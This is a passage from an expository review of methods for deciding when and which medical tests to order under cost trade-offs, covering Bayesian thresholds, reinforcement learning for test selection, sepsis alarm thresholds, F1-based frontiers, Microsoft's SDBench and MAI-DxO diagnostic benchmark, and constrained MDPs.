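The best policy is to keep a running probability that the disease has begun and to test whenever it reaches a threshold $a^*$. A negative result lowers the probability by Bayes' rule to

$$g(a^*) = \frac{\epsilon\,a^*}{1 - (1-\epsilon)\,a^*}$$

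The doctor then goes back to watching the signal until the probability rises to $a^*$ again. The threshold stays the same no matter how many tests have come back negative.

In one numerical example, the test misses 40% of cases and a unit of delay counts as much as 1.5 tests. The doctor tests when the probability of disease reaches 79%, and a negative result lowers it to 60%. This rule needs about 2.1 tests on average. In the simulated case that De Angelis and colleagues plot, the disease began unusually late and the doctor ordered seven tests: five before it began, one that missed it, and one that found it.

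A less sensitive test raises the threshold for testing, because the doctor needs a stronger suspicion to justify a test whose result may well be wrong. Once testing starts, the tests are more frequent, because a negative result barely lowers the probability of disease. With a nearly useless test, the threshold approaches certainty, so the doctor would keep waiting even when almost sure that the patient was ill. The researchers acknowledge that this may be undesirable in practice and suggest an extension in which the doctor can also declare the disease present without a positive test, with a penalty for being wrong.

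### Follow-up in multiple myeloma

Temperature can plausibly be monitored for free, but many diseases can be detected only by a blood test at a hospital. One example is multiple myeloma, a cancer of the plasma cells in the bone marrow. Chemotherapy can bring patients into remission within weeks, but almost all relapse more than once. Doctors watch for relapse by measuring an abnormal antibody in the blood, a marker of the disease.

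de Saporta, Thierry d'Argenlieu and colleagues (2024), in *A Monte-Carlo planning strategy for medical follow-up optimization*, model the doctor's choices at each visit. The doctor gives one of two treatments or none, and schedules the next visit in 15, 30 or 60 days. The cost of each interval is

$$C_V + \kappa\,(\zeta' - \zeta_0)\,r + \beta\,r\,\mathbf{1}\{\zeta = \zeta_0,\ \text{treated}\} + M\,\mathbf{1}\{\zeta' = D\}$$

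Here $r$ is the number of days until the next visit, $\zeta$ is the marker level now and $\zeta'$ is the level at the next visit. The level in remission is $\zeta_0 = 1$, and in the model a patient dies when the marker reaches $D = 40$. The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise.

| Term | Setting | Size of the charge |
|---|---|---|
| Visit | $C_V = 1$ | The unit for all the others |
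| Raised marker | $\kappa = 1/6$ | 5 visits if the marker is one point too high after 30 days |
| Unnecessary treatment | $\beta = 0.1$ | 1.5, 3 or 6 visits, for 15, 30 or 60 days |
| Death | $M = 110$ | 110 visits |

The second term penalizes delay, and the penalty rises steeply. In the faster of the two types of relapse, the untreated marker grows by about 2% a day. If such a relapse begins just after a visit, the penalty for the raised marker is 0.9 if the next visit is 15 days later, 4.1 after 30 days and 23 after 60 days. Doubling the interval from 30 to 60 days increases the penalty more than fivefold because the marker is higher and the formula multiplies it by a longer interval. For the slower type, the penalty after 60 days is 4.3. The doctor does not know in advance which type the patient will have.

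Because the formula uses only the marker level at the next visit, it can also reward waiting longer between visits. Suppose the marker is at 10 and the patient starts the right treatment for the faster type, which brings the level back to normal in about 30 days. If the next visit is after 15 days, the marker is at 3.2 and the formula adds a charge of 5.4. If the next visit is after 60 days, the marker is back to normal and the formula adds nothing, although the patient was just as ill. Charging for the marker's level throughout the interval would remove this incentive.

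The researchers used a French trial that followed 748 patients for up to six years to estimate how fast the marker rises and falls, but the trial did not provide the costs. They arbitrarily set the cost of a visit to 1 and adjusted the other costs through simulation until the results seemed reasonable, with very few deaths and, on average, no more than a quarter of the follow-up under treatment. They chose $\kappa$ so that waiting for another measurement can be better than treating at once when the marker is only slightly raised.

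De Saporta and colleagues set the cost of death so that a patient who relapsed early would rather die than spend the whole follow-up under treatment with a visit every 15 days. That schedule requires 160 visits over about six and a half years, and the visits alone would cost more than death. Death has the same cost whenever it happens and ends all other costs, so an early death can have a lower total cost than a late one. The researchers call the calibration "a very difficult task" and suggest that the costs could differ between patients. The current costs reflect the policy that the researchers considered sensible, and they did not ask patients about it.

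#### How the program chooses the next visit

The doctor sees only a noisy marker reading, so the program keeps a set of possible patient states that fit the results so far, such as "still in remission" or "ten days into a fast relapse". It picks one of these states, tries one of the nine combinations of treatment and interval, and simulates the patient's future to the end of the follow-up. It repeats this hundreds of times, choosing combinations with lower simulated costs more often but still trying the others, and then recommends the one with the lowest average cost. After the next real measurement, it updates the set of states and plans again. This method is called Monte-Carlo planning.

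Each simulated future needs a rule for the later decisions. The researchers used one that always gives the right drug for the simulated disease and schedules a visit every 15 days. No doctor could follow this rule, because it depends on the hidden state, but that state is available to the program in its own simulations. Making the later decisions at random instead gave very poor results.

In simulations of 500 patients per strategy, the planner had a lower average cost than a fixed schedule and kept patients under treatment for less time, but it required more visits. Under the fixed schedule, patients came every 60 days and were treated once the marker exceeded 5, until it returned to normal. Patients relapsed slightly earlier under the lowest-cost version of the planner than under an older method that solves a simplified form of the problem exactly. Another version delayed relapse the longest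 but required more visits.

The fixed schedule also used a cruder treatment rule, so this comparison does not show how much flexible timing alone helps. A better comparison would have been with a planner that could choose the treatment but had to keep to 60-day visits. The planner that was tested had the further advantage of simulating futures with the same model that generated the test patients. The researchers call it "a daring assumption" that the model is known. They also leave out resistance to treatment, which would make later relapses harder to control.

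### Choosing what to measure and when

Every visit in the myeloma model produces the same measurement, but doctors often have to choose between tests as well as dates. Dinh, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Nonmyopic Objective Cost-Tradeoff Acquisition for Longitudinal Data*, present a method for this called CAPE. At visit $t$, it scores a plan $v$ for the remaining visits, up to the last visit $L$, by

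$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=t+1}^{L} \ell_k(v)\Big] + \alpha \sum_{(m,t') \in v} c^m$$

The prediction error $\ell_k$ at visit $k$ depends only on measurements taken by then. The second sum adds the cost $c^m$ of each planned measurement, and $\alpha$ sets how much prediction error counts as equal to one unit of cost.

This objective has no separate penalty for delay, but postponing a useful test still adds error at every visit until the test is done. A test at the fifth visit, for example, cannot improve the predictions for the first four. A program that optimizes only one step ahead may skip an early test whose value appears later, and it cannot go back to run that test.

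CAPE does not use reinforcement learning, which the researchers consider hard to train for this problem. They know what happened to the patients in the training data, so they can calculate how well each plan would have worked for each patient. CAPE groups patients who benefit from similar plans and stores the best plan for each group. For a new patient, it finds the closest group, carries out only the next step of that group's plan, and searches for the closest group again once the results are in.

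The researchers tested CAPE on artificial data, mental-health surveys, and the records of 4,796 people in a knee osteoarthritis study with seven visits over eight years. It generally predicted better than six other methods at a similar cost, including several that use reinforcement learning. Extra measurement often improved predictions only slightly. A common measure of how well predictions rank patients runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect. On this measure, CAPE scored 0.815 for the severity of arthritis on X-rays at an average measurement cost of 9.1, and 0.835 at 33.8. For knee pain, it scored about 0.63 at the lower cost, and doubling the cost brought no improvement.

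These scores measure forecast quality, but a better forecast may not help the patient. The objective penalises a missed deterioration no more than an equally confident false alarm. It also gives every visit the same weight, even if treatment would help only at the early ones.

### When a warning comes too late

In intensive care, a delay of hours can take a patient past the point where treatment helps. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) defines a medical dead-end as a state from which the patient will die whatever treatment follows. A warning after that point cannot save the patient, so for survival it is equivalent to a missed case.

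Their method uses reinforcement learning to find treatments to avoid, which they consider more realistic than finding the best treatment from limited records. It learns two value functions. The first uses a reward of −1 for death and 0 otherwise. Its optimal value, $Q_D(s,a)$, is the negative of the lowest possible probability of death after treatment $a$ in state $s$. A state is a dead-end if this probability is 1 for every treatment. The second uses a reward of +1 for recovery and serves as a check. The researchers prove that a policy meets a specific safety condition if it chooses each treatment with a probability of at most $1 + Q_D(s,a)$. Under this condition, for example, a treatment that leads to death or a dead-end at least 80% of the time makes up at most 20% of the choices in that state.

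Fatemi and colleagues applied the method to the records of 19,611 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, of whom 1,881 died. The program raised a red flag when the median estimates across the 25 possible treatments put the risk of death above 25% and the chance of recovery below 75%. A red flag therefore means that the risk of death is high but death is far from certain, and they warn against reading it as proof of a dead-end.

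At 48 hours before the last record, the method identified 2.7% of the patients who died and 0.2% of those who survived as already past saving. If these rates held for all 282 deaths and 2,660 survivors in the test data, the method would give about 8 correct warnings and 5 false ones. Warnings became more common as death approached, but only 13.9% of those who died had a red flag throughout their last eight hours. The estimated values began to fall 4 to 8 hours before the first flag, and the researchers think this decline could give doctors an earlier signal.

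We cannot confirm from the records that any of these patients was beyond help, because nobody tried the other treatments on them. The method also scores a death in an hour and a death in three days the same, at −1. The researchers considered timing only afterwards, when they checked how early the flags appeared.

*Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) extends the method by estimating the range of possible outcomes for each treatment instead of only the average, so a cautious hospital can base decisions on the worse outcomes in that range. The data covered 6,188 patients with sepsis, 836 of whom died, in hourly steps instead of four-hour ones. They came from a newer edition of the same hospital database, so this study, like the original, did not test the method at another hospital.

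### Different alarm thresholds for different patients

The harm of a missed or late warning also varies between patients. *Optimizing the Implementation of Clinical Predictive Models to Minimize National Costs* (Rogers, Boussina and colleagues, 2023) examined what this means for sepsis alarms, using 670 patients at a Californian health system who had severe sepsis or septic shock but had come to hospital mainly for another reason. It compared the payment for each patient from Medicare, the American public insurance programme mainly for older people, with the payment for a similar patient without sepsis. The extra cost averaged about $24,000 across types of diagnosis (median about $8,000) and reached $85,000 per patient in the most expensive of 16 broad categories.

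The researchers then chose a separate alarm threshold for each category to minimise the total cost of missed sepsis and false alarms. The one-step treatment threshold shows why these alarm thresholds should differ. If a false alarm costs $1,200 everywhere, doctors should respond once the risk reaches 1.4% where a missed case costs $85,000, but only once it reaches 13% where a missed case costs $8,000. The frequency of sepsis also matters, because the same alarm score usually means a lower risk in a department where sepsis is rare.

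In simulations scaled up to the whole country, an alarm that caught 80% of cases in every category would save Medicare up to $3.9 billion a year. A single threshold chosen to minimise cost would save up to $4.3 billion, and separate thresholds up to $4.6 billion. Separate thresholds helped more when the alarm was less accurate, raising the savings from $3.0 billion to as much as $3.7 billion. The simulations count the whole extra cost of sepsis as the cost of missing it, which assumes that early treatment could prevent all of that cost. They also treat each case as either caught or missed, so an alarm an hour before collapse counts as much as one a day before.

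Minimizing total cost can also increase missed cases in one group of patients. Suppose two departments each have 100 patients with sepsis, and a missed case costs $85,000 in the first and $8,000 in the second. An alarm that catches 80 patients in each department misses 40 in total, at a cost of $1.86 million. If it instead catches 95 in the first and 60 in the second, it misses 45 in total and the cost falls to $745,000, but missed cases in the second department double from 20 to 40.

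This objection is stronger because the prices come from Medicare payments, which measure what sepsis costs the insurer. Rogers and colleagues left out the value of lives saved. In some types of diagnosis, patients with sepsis cost less than those without it, possibly because some of them died sooner. If missing sepsis appears to save money, the way to minimize cost is never to raise an alarm.

Including the harm to patients lowers both thresholds. If missing sepsis adds a one-in-ten chance of death in both departments, and the hospital values a death at $1 million, each missed case costs another $100,000. The thresholds then fall from 1.4% and 13% to 0.6% and 1.1%, so most of the difference between the departments in this example came from leaving deaths out of the cost.

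Some difference would remain, and it need not be unfair. A single threshold does not guarantee equal protection either, because the same alarm can be more accurate for some patients than for others. A hospital could require the alarm to catch at least 80% of cases in every department and let thresholds vary within that limit. It would first need to know how many cases the alarm would miss in each department, but the main results of the sepsis study give total savings and overall accuracy.

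## Leaving the price open and mapping the trade-offs

Engineers who cannot defend one price for a missed case can compute the best policy at many prices and show clinicians what each policy would achieve. The clinicians can then choose between outcomes, such as missing 15 patients in every 1,000 with $50 of tests per patient or missing 12 with $200, without first setting a price on a missed case.

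The table gives an invented example in which every policy raises the same number of false alarms.

| Policy | Cost of tests per patient | Missed per 1,000 patients | Cost of each further case found |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0 | 100 | – |
| B | $20 | 40 | $333 |
| C | $50 | 15 | $1,200 |
| D | $200 | 12 | $50,000 |

These four policies form a Pareto frontier. A policy that cost $60 and missed 30 patients would not belong on it, because policy C misses fewer patients for less money. Moving from B to C costs an extra $30,000 per 1,000 patients and finds 25 more cases, at $1,200 each. A clinician who chooses C therefore values finding one more case at between $1,200 and $50,000. The main practical argument for showing clinicians the frontier is that they can agree on C even if their valuations differ by a factor of 40.

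Choosing a point on the curve still sets at least a rough price on missed disease, and if two hospitals choose different points, they will apply the uneven standards that a common price would remove. The bend in the curve, where extra spending starts to buy very little, is a poor guide to which point to choose. Its position depends on which tests exist and what they cost, and would be the same whether the disease was a heart attack or a mild rash.

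### Why accuracy misleads when disease is rare

Yu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cost-Effective Medical Diagnosis*, computed frontiers of this kind from hospital records. One task was to detect an abnormally low blood level of ferritin, a protein that stores iron, from other laboratory tests. Of the 43,472 patients, 8.9% had a low level, so a program that called everyone normal would be right 91.1% of the time but miss every patient with low ferritin.

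Suppose that another program examines 1,000 such patients, finds 60 of the 89 with low ferritin and raises 70 false alarms. It is right 90.1% of the time, so on accuracy it loses to the program that does nothing. Yu and colleagues therefore use the F1 score, a standard measure for rare conditions:

$$F_1 = \frac{TP}{TP + \tfrac{1}{2}(FP + FN)}$$

$TP$ is the share of all patients who are true positives, or sick patients the program detects. $FP$ is the share who are healthy but flagged as sick, and $FN$ is the share who are sick but missed. True negatives, or healthy patients correctly cleared, don't add to the score directly, so calling everyone normal scores 0. The program that finds 60 patients scores $60 / (60 + 49.5)$, or about 0.55.

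Standard reinforcement learning cannot maximise this score because it averages a reward over patients, and the reward for a given outcome has to be fixed. Under F1, the right reward for one patient depends on how the program does with all the others. In the example, detecting one more sick patient raises the score by 0.0066 and avoiding one false alarm raises it by 0.0025, so a detection is worth about 2.6 false alarms. If the program had found only 20 of the 89 sick patients, with the same 70 false alarms, one more detection would be worth about eight false alarms.

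### From one score to many weighted problems

Yu and colleagues want the policy with the highest F1 score at every possible testing budget $B$. They use the fact that F1 rises whenever the share of true positives or true negatives rises. Suppose the best policy at budget $B$ has a true-positive share of $K$. No other policy within the budget can detect at least as many sick patients and also clear more healthy ones, because its F1 score would then be higher. The best policy therefore also solves a simpler problem, which is to clear as many healthy patients as possible while spending at most $B$ and keeping the share of true positives at $K$ or higher.

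The plainer problem contains no ratio. The true negatives $TN$, the true positives and the testing cost are each an average over patients, and each is a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each state. In a problem built only from such sums, adjustable prices known as Lagrange multipliers can do the work of the limits. This leaves

$$\max_\pi \; TN(\pi) + \lambda\, TP(\pi) + \rho\, \text{Cost}(\pi), \qquad \lambda \ge 0,\; \rho \le 0$$

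Ordinary reinforcement learning can solve this problem. The reward is 1 for clearing a healthy patient and $\lambda$ for detecting a sick one, with a penalty for each test that is proportional to its price and weighted by $\rho$. The researchers prove that every policy on the frontier of F1 against cost is a solution for some pair of $\lambda$ and $\rho$. They trained policies for 190 pairs, plotted each policy's F1 score against its cost, and took the upper edge of the points as the frontier.

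Each of the 190 problems is of the kind that Bayer-Zubek and Dietterich solved, with prices set in advance and a missed case counting $\lambda$ times as much as a false alarm. The method tries many prices and leaves the choice among them until people can see the consequences.

The proof also assumes that training finds the exact best policy for each pair of weights, which rarely happens with neural networks, and it allows policies that involve chance. If a budget falls between two neighbouring points on the frontier, as in the earlier example where a program would never choose to test every second patient, the best option may be to assign each patient to one of two policies at random, which few hospitals would want to explain to patients.

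A more practical problem is how the researchers drew the frontier. They scored all 190 policies on the test patients and kept the best, which favours policies that happened to suit those patients. The risk of bias is greatest in their smallest task, predicting death from sepsis, where the test set had 579 patients and about 84 deaths. If a policy with an F1 score of 0.56 identified five fewer of the patients who died, its score would fall by roughly 0.04, and many of the methods in the study differ by about that much. Choosing the policies on one group of patients and scoring them once on another would remove the bias.

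### The imputer, the classifier and the panel selector

Because a policy can meet so many combinations of missing results, Yu and colleagues divided the work among three modules.

The imputer estimates the missing results from the observed ones. The researchers trained it beforehand on records with random entries hidden, to expose it to many patterns of missing data. The classifier uses the completed record to calculate the probability of disease. The panel selector then either orders another panel (a group of tests that a laboratory runs together) or stops and labels the patient positive or negative. It receives the completed record, the classifier's probabilities and a list of which results were measured, since those are more reliable than the estimates.

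The selector learns by proximal policy optimisation, a common reinforcement-learning method that makes better-rewarded actions more likely but limits how much each update can change the policy. Training alternates between the selector, with the classifier held fixed, and the classifier, which learns from the partly complete records that the selector has produced. One version of the system starts with an untrained classifier, and another starts with a pretrained one.

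Besides low ferritin, they tested two predictions on intensive-care records from MIMIC-III, a public American database. The first was whether a patient would develop acute kidney injury within 72 hours of admission, using 23,950 stays, 16.5% of which involved the injury. The second was whether a patient with sepsis would die in hospital, using 5,783 patients, 14.5% of whom died. The baselines included standard classifiers given every test result, the same classifiers given the same two panels for every patient, randomly chosen panels, and an earlier reinforcement-learning method. The table gives the F1 score and average test cost for some of them.

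| Method | Low ferritin | Kidney injury | Death from sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best classifier with every panel | 0.627, $290 | 0.494, $591 | 0.517, $591 |
| LightGBM (decision trees) with the same two panels for everyone | 0.571, $92 | 0.491, $92 | 0.502, $92 |
| The new system's other modules with a fixed pair of panels | 0.585, $74 | 0.434, $98 | 0.500, $90 |
| Earlier reinforcement-learning method | 0.554, $256 | 0.283, $326 | 0.112, $301 |
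| New system, classifier trained in advance | 0.607, $80 | 0.519, $90 | 0.567, $85 |
| New system, classifier trained from nothing | 0.624, $62 | 0.495, $97 | 0.562, $90 |

The paper reports savings of up to 85% in testing cost, from $591 to $90. But the arterial blood gas panel alone accounts for $473 of the $591. Giving every patient only the blood count and the metabolic panel costs $92, which saves 84% without a learned policy. For kidney injury, this fixed choice with LightGBM scores 0.491, compared with 0.495 or 0.519 for the new system.

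The case for learning is stronger in the other two tasks. In sepsis, the new system leads the two-panel LightGBM by about 0.06 at almost the same cost. But the two-panel LightGBM scored 0.864 for sepsis on the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well predictions rank patients, while the new system scored at most 0.845. This contradicts the paper's statement that two-panel models did much worse on both of its measures.

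Low ferritin shows the clearest gain, with the policy scoring higher than the fixed panels for about a third less money. Even here, though, comparing the policy with the full price of $290 makes its savings look larger than they should. The available panels include both basic and comprehensive versions of the metabolic panel and the blood count, and judging by the number of tests in each, the comprehensive versions contain everything in the basic ones. At the paper's listed prices, four panels would supply all 39 tests for $198, which reduces the policy's saving from 79% to 69%.

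### The exchange rate hidden in F1

F1 looks neutral between the two kinds of error, since it gives $FP$ and $FN$ the same factor of one half. It is not neutral, as a little algebra shows. The four shares add up to 1, so the score can also take the form $2TP/(1 + TP - TN)$. If the highest score that any policy can reach is $F$, then the policy that reaches it also maximises

$$(2 - F)\,TP + F\,TN$$

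Missing a sick patient loses $2 - F$ and a false alarm loses $F$, so a missed patient counts as $(2-F)/F$ false alarms and the treatment threshold is $F/2$.

For Yu and colleagues' second version of the system, this makes a missed case worth 2.2 false alarms for low ferritin, 3.0 for kidney injury and 2.6 for death from sepsis. Failing to predict a death from sepsis therefore counts for only slightly more than missing low ferritin. The ratios differ because some conditions are harder to predict than others, and a better classifier would lower the weight given to a missed case even if the patients were just as ill. F1 would match the priorities of a hospital that regards a missed case as 20 times as bad as a false alarm only if the best possible score were about 0.1.

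The researchers note that their method also works with the AM score, which averages the share of sick patients detected and the share of healthy patients cleared. For low ferritin, switching to this score makes a missed case count as much as about 10 false alarms, up from 2.2, because the score gives more weight to errors in the rarer group. Most clinicians would have no reason to suspect that the choice of score had such a large effect.

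A frontier of F1 against cost leaves the price of tests open, but it implicitly fixes how much a missed case counts relative to a false alarm. A simple remedy is to plot each trained policy's rate of missed cases, rate of false alarms and testing cost instead of F1. Clinicians could then see how many patients each policy misses.

### Whether the frontier needs reinforcement learning

Any method with an adjustable setting can trace a curve of accuracy against cost. The usual alternative to reinforcement learning is greedy selection, which looks one test ahead. At each step, the program estimates how much each remaining test would reduce its uncertainty about the diagnosis, divides by the test's price and orders the best. With $Y$ for the diagnosis, $X_a$ for the unknown result of test $a$ and $x_S$ for the results so far, it picks the test with the largest

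$$\frac{I(Y; X_a \mid x_S)}{c(a)}$$

where $I$ is the mutual information, the expected fall in uncertainty in bits. The program stops when no test offers enough information for its price, and moving that cut-off up or down traces the curve.

Greedy selection fails when a test is useful only because it shows which test to order next. In the example from Aronsson and colleagues, where one measurement reveals which of twenty others matters, the first measurement may carry no information about the diagnosis, so a greedy program would not order it. *AFABench* includes an artificial data set built to expose this weakness. The evidence is mixed on how often real work-ups look like that. The one-step method that Bayer-Zubek and Dietterich tested did very well on some data sets and badly on others. In 2023, Ian Covert and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate the ideal greedy choice, and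 it outperformed many existing methods in their experiments.

Planning ahead does not require reinforcement learning either, as Dinh and colleagues showed with CAPE. Other researchers do not tailor tests to each patient at all. CoAI, which Gabriel Erion and colleagues published in 2022, estimates how much each measurement contributes to a prediction, then picks one set for everyone with the same budget. On three data sets, covering bleeding disorders after injury, deaths in intensive care and deaths among outpatients, it reportedly trained faster and was more accurate at lower cost than rival methods, including one that used reinforcement learning. This agrees with the results for kidney injury, where two fixed panels did nearly as well as a learned policy and the older reinforcement-learning method did far worse than either. Yu and colleagues suspect that the older method became unstable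 because it used one network both to choose tests and to learn the rewards.

Small data sets are a problem for every method that learns from patient data. ACTMED, a 2025 system from Mihaela van der Schaar's group at the University of Cambridge, uses Bayesian experimental design instead of training a policy. For each candidate test, a language model generates plausible results for the patient, and the system calculates how much those results would reduce uncertainty about the diagnosis. It then recommends the test with the largest expected reduction. This requires no training data for the particular disease, but it relies on the language model's estimates of how likely each result is, and errors in those estimates would lead to poor choices of test.

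Methods that aim only to reduce uncertainty also fail to account for harm. A result that lowers the chance of a heart attack from 5% to 1% removes about 0.2 bits of uncertainty. A result that moves two harmless explanations for a rash from even odds to nine to one removes about 0.5 bits. A program that counts only bits would rank the second result higher. Its designers could correct this by weighting diagnoses by their seriousness, but they would then have to decide again how much each missed disease matters.

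Reinforcement learning is easier to justify where costs depend on the whole course of the work-up. ED-Copilot, a 2024 system for emergency departments, treats time as the main cost. It uses a medical language model to represent the patient and reinforcement learning to suggest laboratory tests, aiming to predict outcomes such as death while keeping the wait short. In reported calculations from past records, it predicted outcomes better than the baselines and cut the average wait from four hours to two, but this reduction was not observed in actual patients.

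### Microsoft's benchmark and its gatekeeper

These systems choose from a short list of tests for a single condition. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) studies the trade-off between accuracy and cost when a doctor or a program can ask any question and order any test. The Microsoft researchers built the Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark (SDBench) from 304 consecutive cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between 2017 and 2025. These are teaching cases, chosen because they are hard.

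Each case begins with two or three sentences about the patient. The participant can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis, but can commit only once and cannot defer to a specialist. A language model that has the whole case file, including the answer, acts as a gatekeeper. It reveals a finding only when asked for it, refuses vague requests and does not interpret results.

Participants often ordered tests that the published case did not mention. At first the gatekeeper replied that the result was not available, but this hinted that the participant was on the wrong track. The researchers then had the gatekeeper invent realistic results consistent with the rest of the case. Doctors reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's replies, flagged eight as possible problems, and decided that none had given the diagnosis away. Because the invented results fit the true disease, they probably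 contain fewer misleading findings than real tests do. An unnecessary scan in the benchmark costs money, but it is less likely than a real one to show a harmless shadow that leads to a biopsy.

Costs are in dollars. A round of questions counts as one doctor's visit and costs $300. Ordering a test ends the visit, so alternating between questions and tests costs more than asking all the questions at once. Another language model matches each test to a billing code, and the price comes from the 2023 price list of one large American health system. Nori and colleagues present money as a rough stand-in for discomfort, delay and the other burdens of testing.

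They also built a system to take the benchmark, the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), in which a single language model plays five doctors in turn. One keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses, and another proposes up to three tests that would best tell them apart. A third argues against the leading diagnosis, a fourth objects to expensive tests that would reveal little, and a fifth checks the others' work. The five debate until they agree on the next step. The researchers tried five variants, including one that answers immediately from the opening sentences, one that may only ask questions, one that keeps a running estimate of its spending, and one that combines the answers of several panels.

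The main results in the 2025 preprint, with OpenAI's o3 as the model inside MAI-DxO, were as follows.

| Participant | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 20% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o with simple instructions | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 with simple instructions | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO, cheaper setting | 79.9% | $2,397 |
| MAI-DxO, most accurate setting | 85.5% | $7,184 |

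The cheaper setting of MAI-DxO diagnosed more accurately than o3 alone at less than a third of the cost, so much of o3's spending on tests did not improve its accuracy. Moving from the cheaper setting to the most accurate one adds $4,787 per case and yields 5.6 more correct diagnoses per 100 cases, or about $85,000 for each additional correct diagnosis. A hospital should be able to read this kind of figure from a frontier.

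MAI-DxO limits spending through written instructions to an off-the-shelf model, not through training to minimise a cost. The same instructions raised the accuracy of models from several companies by an average of 11 percentage points, so the system is easy to move from one model to another. But it has no weight like $\lambda$ to adjust, so a hospital that wanted it to miss fewer cancers would have to reword the instructions and measure the effect. The five variants also may not lie on the true frontier, since better instructions might lead to more diagnoses for the same money.

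The scoring does not separate dangerous misses from harmless ones. A third language model, the judge, compares each diagnosis with the published one and scores it from 1 to 5. A 4 means that the patient's care would stay largely the same, and a 1 means that following the diagnosis would probably do harm. The headline accuracy, however, counts a 4 or 5 as correct and any lower score as wrong. Even a 1 describes how far the answer was from the truth, not what would happen to a patient who went without the right treatment.

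The benchmark also doesn't measure false alarms. The Decoder's *Microsoft’s MAI-DxO boosts AI diagnostic accuracy and cuts costs* reports that the researchers acknowledge it has no healthy patients and no benign conditions. The benchmark therefore would not penalize a system that suspected a rare disease in everyone, though such a system would do a great deal of damage in a general practice, where most patients have nothing rare.

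The comparison also put the doctors at a disadvantage. According to Microsoft AI's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, the 21 practising physicians, from the United States and Britain, were generalists working on cases that would normally go to specialists, and they could not consult colleagues as they normally would.

### The version in *Science*

*Science* published a revised study on 22 October 2026. It adds 325 cases from MIMIC-IV-ED, a database of emergency-department visits, all involving patients the hospital later admitted. MAI-DxO now runs on OpenAI's GPT-5. According to figures quoted from the paper in *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026), it correctly diagnosed 83.2% of the journal cases, against 36.1% for generalist physicians, and 80.3% of the emergency cases, against 46.8%.

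The "4 times" in that headline depends on which doctors one counts. The system was nearly four times as accurate as doctors who worked without reference materials, who got 22% of the journal cases right, but only 2.3 times as accurate as those who could consult them, who got 36% right. On the emergency cases, the ratio falls to 1.7. Doctors at work can look things up, so the smaller ratios are fairer.

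The emergency cases are the more informative half of the study. Their diagnoses include common conditions, and a language model is less likely to have been trained on the records because only approved researchers can obtain them. The journal cases have been in print for up to nine years, so models may have been trained on them. The 2025 preprint set aside the 56 most recent cases to reduce this risk, since many were published after the tested models' training data ended, but that safeguard weakens as newer models replace older ones.

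MAI-DxO's reported saving has grown since the preprint, in which its cheaper setting cost about a fifth less than the physicians' work-ups. In the new version, its tests cost between a third and a half as much as the physicians' tests, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*. The model and the mix of cases also changed, so the orchestration may explain little of the larger saving. Both figures are based on list prices for simulated tests, and no hospital has yet achieved these savings in practice.

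The new cases still lack healthy patients, because everyone in the emergency set was ill enough to be admitted. Most of the heart attacks that emergency departments miss, however, are in people they send home. An accuracy of 80.3% also means about 64 wrong diagnoses in 325, and it does not distinguish overlooked heart attacks from misidentified viral infections.

Microsoft plans to try the system at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Lapid, in *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor*, reports that researchers will test how well it can triage patients in emergency-department waiting rooms, or decide who needs care first. Triage takes a different skill from naming a rare disease. Many people in a waiting room have nothing serious, and a triage nurse has to recognize the patients who need urgent care, even if she can't name their conditions.

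## Limiting missed disease by a constraint

A hospital that cannot agree on a price for missed disease can set a limit on it instead. For example, it might accept at most 30 missed cases per 1,000 patients and look for the cheapest policy within that limit. People who favour limits argue that minimising total cost allows any harm that has a price, as long as the saving is large enough.

Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, writes that designers should not represent hard clinical exclusions, which are things a system must never do, only as large negative rewards, because optimisation can trade them away. Suppose a designer sets a penalty of 1,000 units for discharging a patient with chest pain before the troponin result is back. On a crowded night, when an empty bed is worth 1,200 units, the program will discharge the patient. The designer could raise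 the penalty, but would have to foresee every saving that might exceed it. It is safer to remove discharge from the available actions until the result arrives, because the program then cannot choose it, however large the saving.

A rule like this can only forbid something that the system can detect at the time, such as a missing troponin result. It cannot forbid missing a heart attack, because nobody yet knows which patients are having one. Since the only way to be sure of missing nobody is to treat everybody, a limit on missed disease has to apply to the average over many patients and allow for some misses. Zhao warns that limits on the average may not be enough when a rare violation is severe, and that guardrails on individual actions and the authority of clinicians may also be necessary.

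### The constrained problem

An MDP with limits on some of its average costs is a constrained MDP. Let $R(\pi)$ be the average resource cost per patient under policy $\pi$, $M(\pi)$ the share of all patients whom the policy misses, and $\varepsilon$ the limit on that share. The problem is then

$$\min_\pi R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad M(\pi) \le \varepsilon$$

Programs usually solve it by replacing the limit with an adjustable price $\lambda$, the Lagrange multiplier, and minimising

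$$L(\pi, \lambda) = R(\pi) + \lambda\,[M(\pi) - \varepsilon]$$

Yu and colleagues, who mapped the trade-off between F1 and testing cost, tried many fixed multipliers and compared the results. In constrained training, the program searches for the right multiplier itself. It alternates between improving the policy at the current price and correcting the price:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\{0,\; \lambda + \eta\,[\hat{M} - \varepsilon]\}$$

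$\hat{M}$ is the share of patients missed in the latest round of training, and $\eta$ is the step size. The penalty rises when the policy misses more patients than the limit allows and falls when it misses fewer.

The designer also has to choose whether to limit the number of missed cases per 1,000 patients or the share of sick patients who are missed. A limit of 30 missed cases per 1,000 patients allows a clinic where 10% of patients are sick to miss 30% of them. A clinic where 2% are sick has only 20 cases per 1,000, so it could discharge everyone without testing and stay within the limit. Limiting the share of sick patients who are missed avoids this problem.

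### When no price meets the limit

The earlier worked example, in which 10% of patients have the disease, shows how a limit on missed cases differs from a penalty for each one. Here the resource cost includes the test and any false alarms, but not missed cases.

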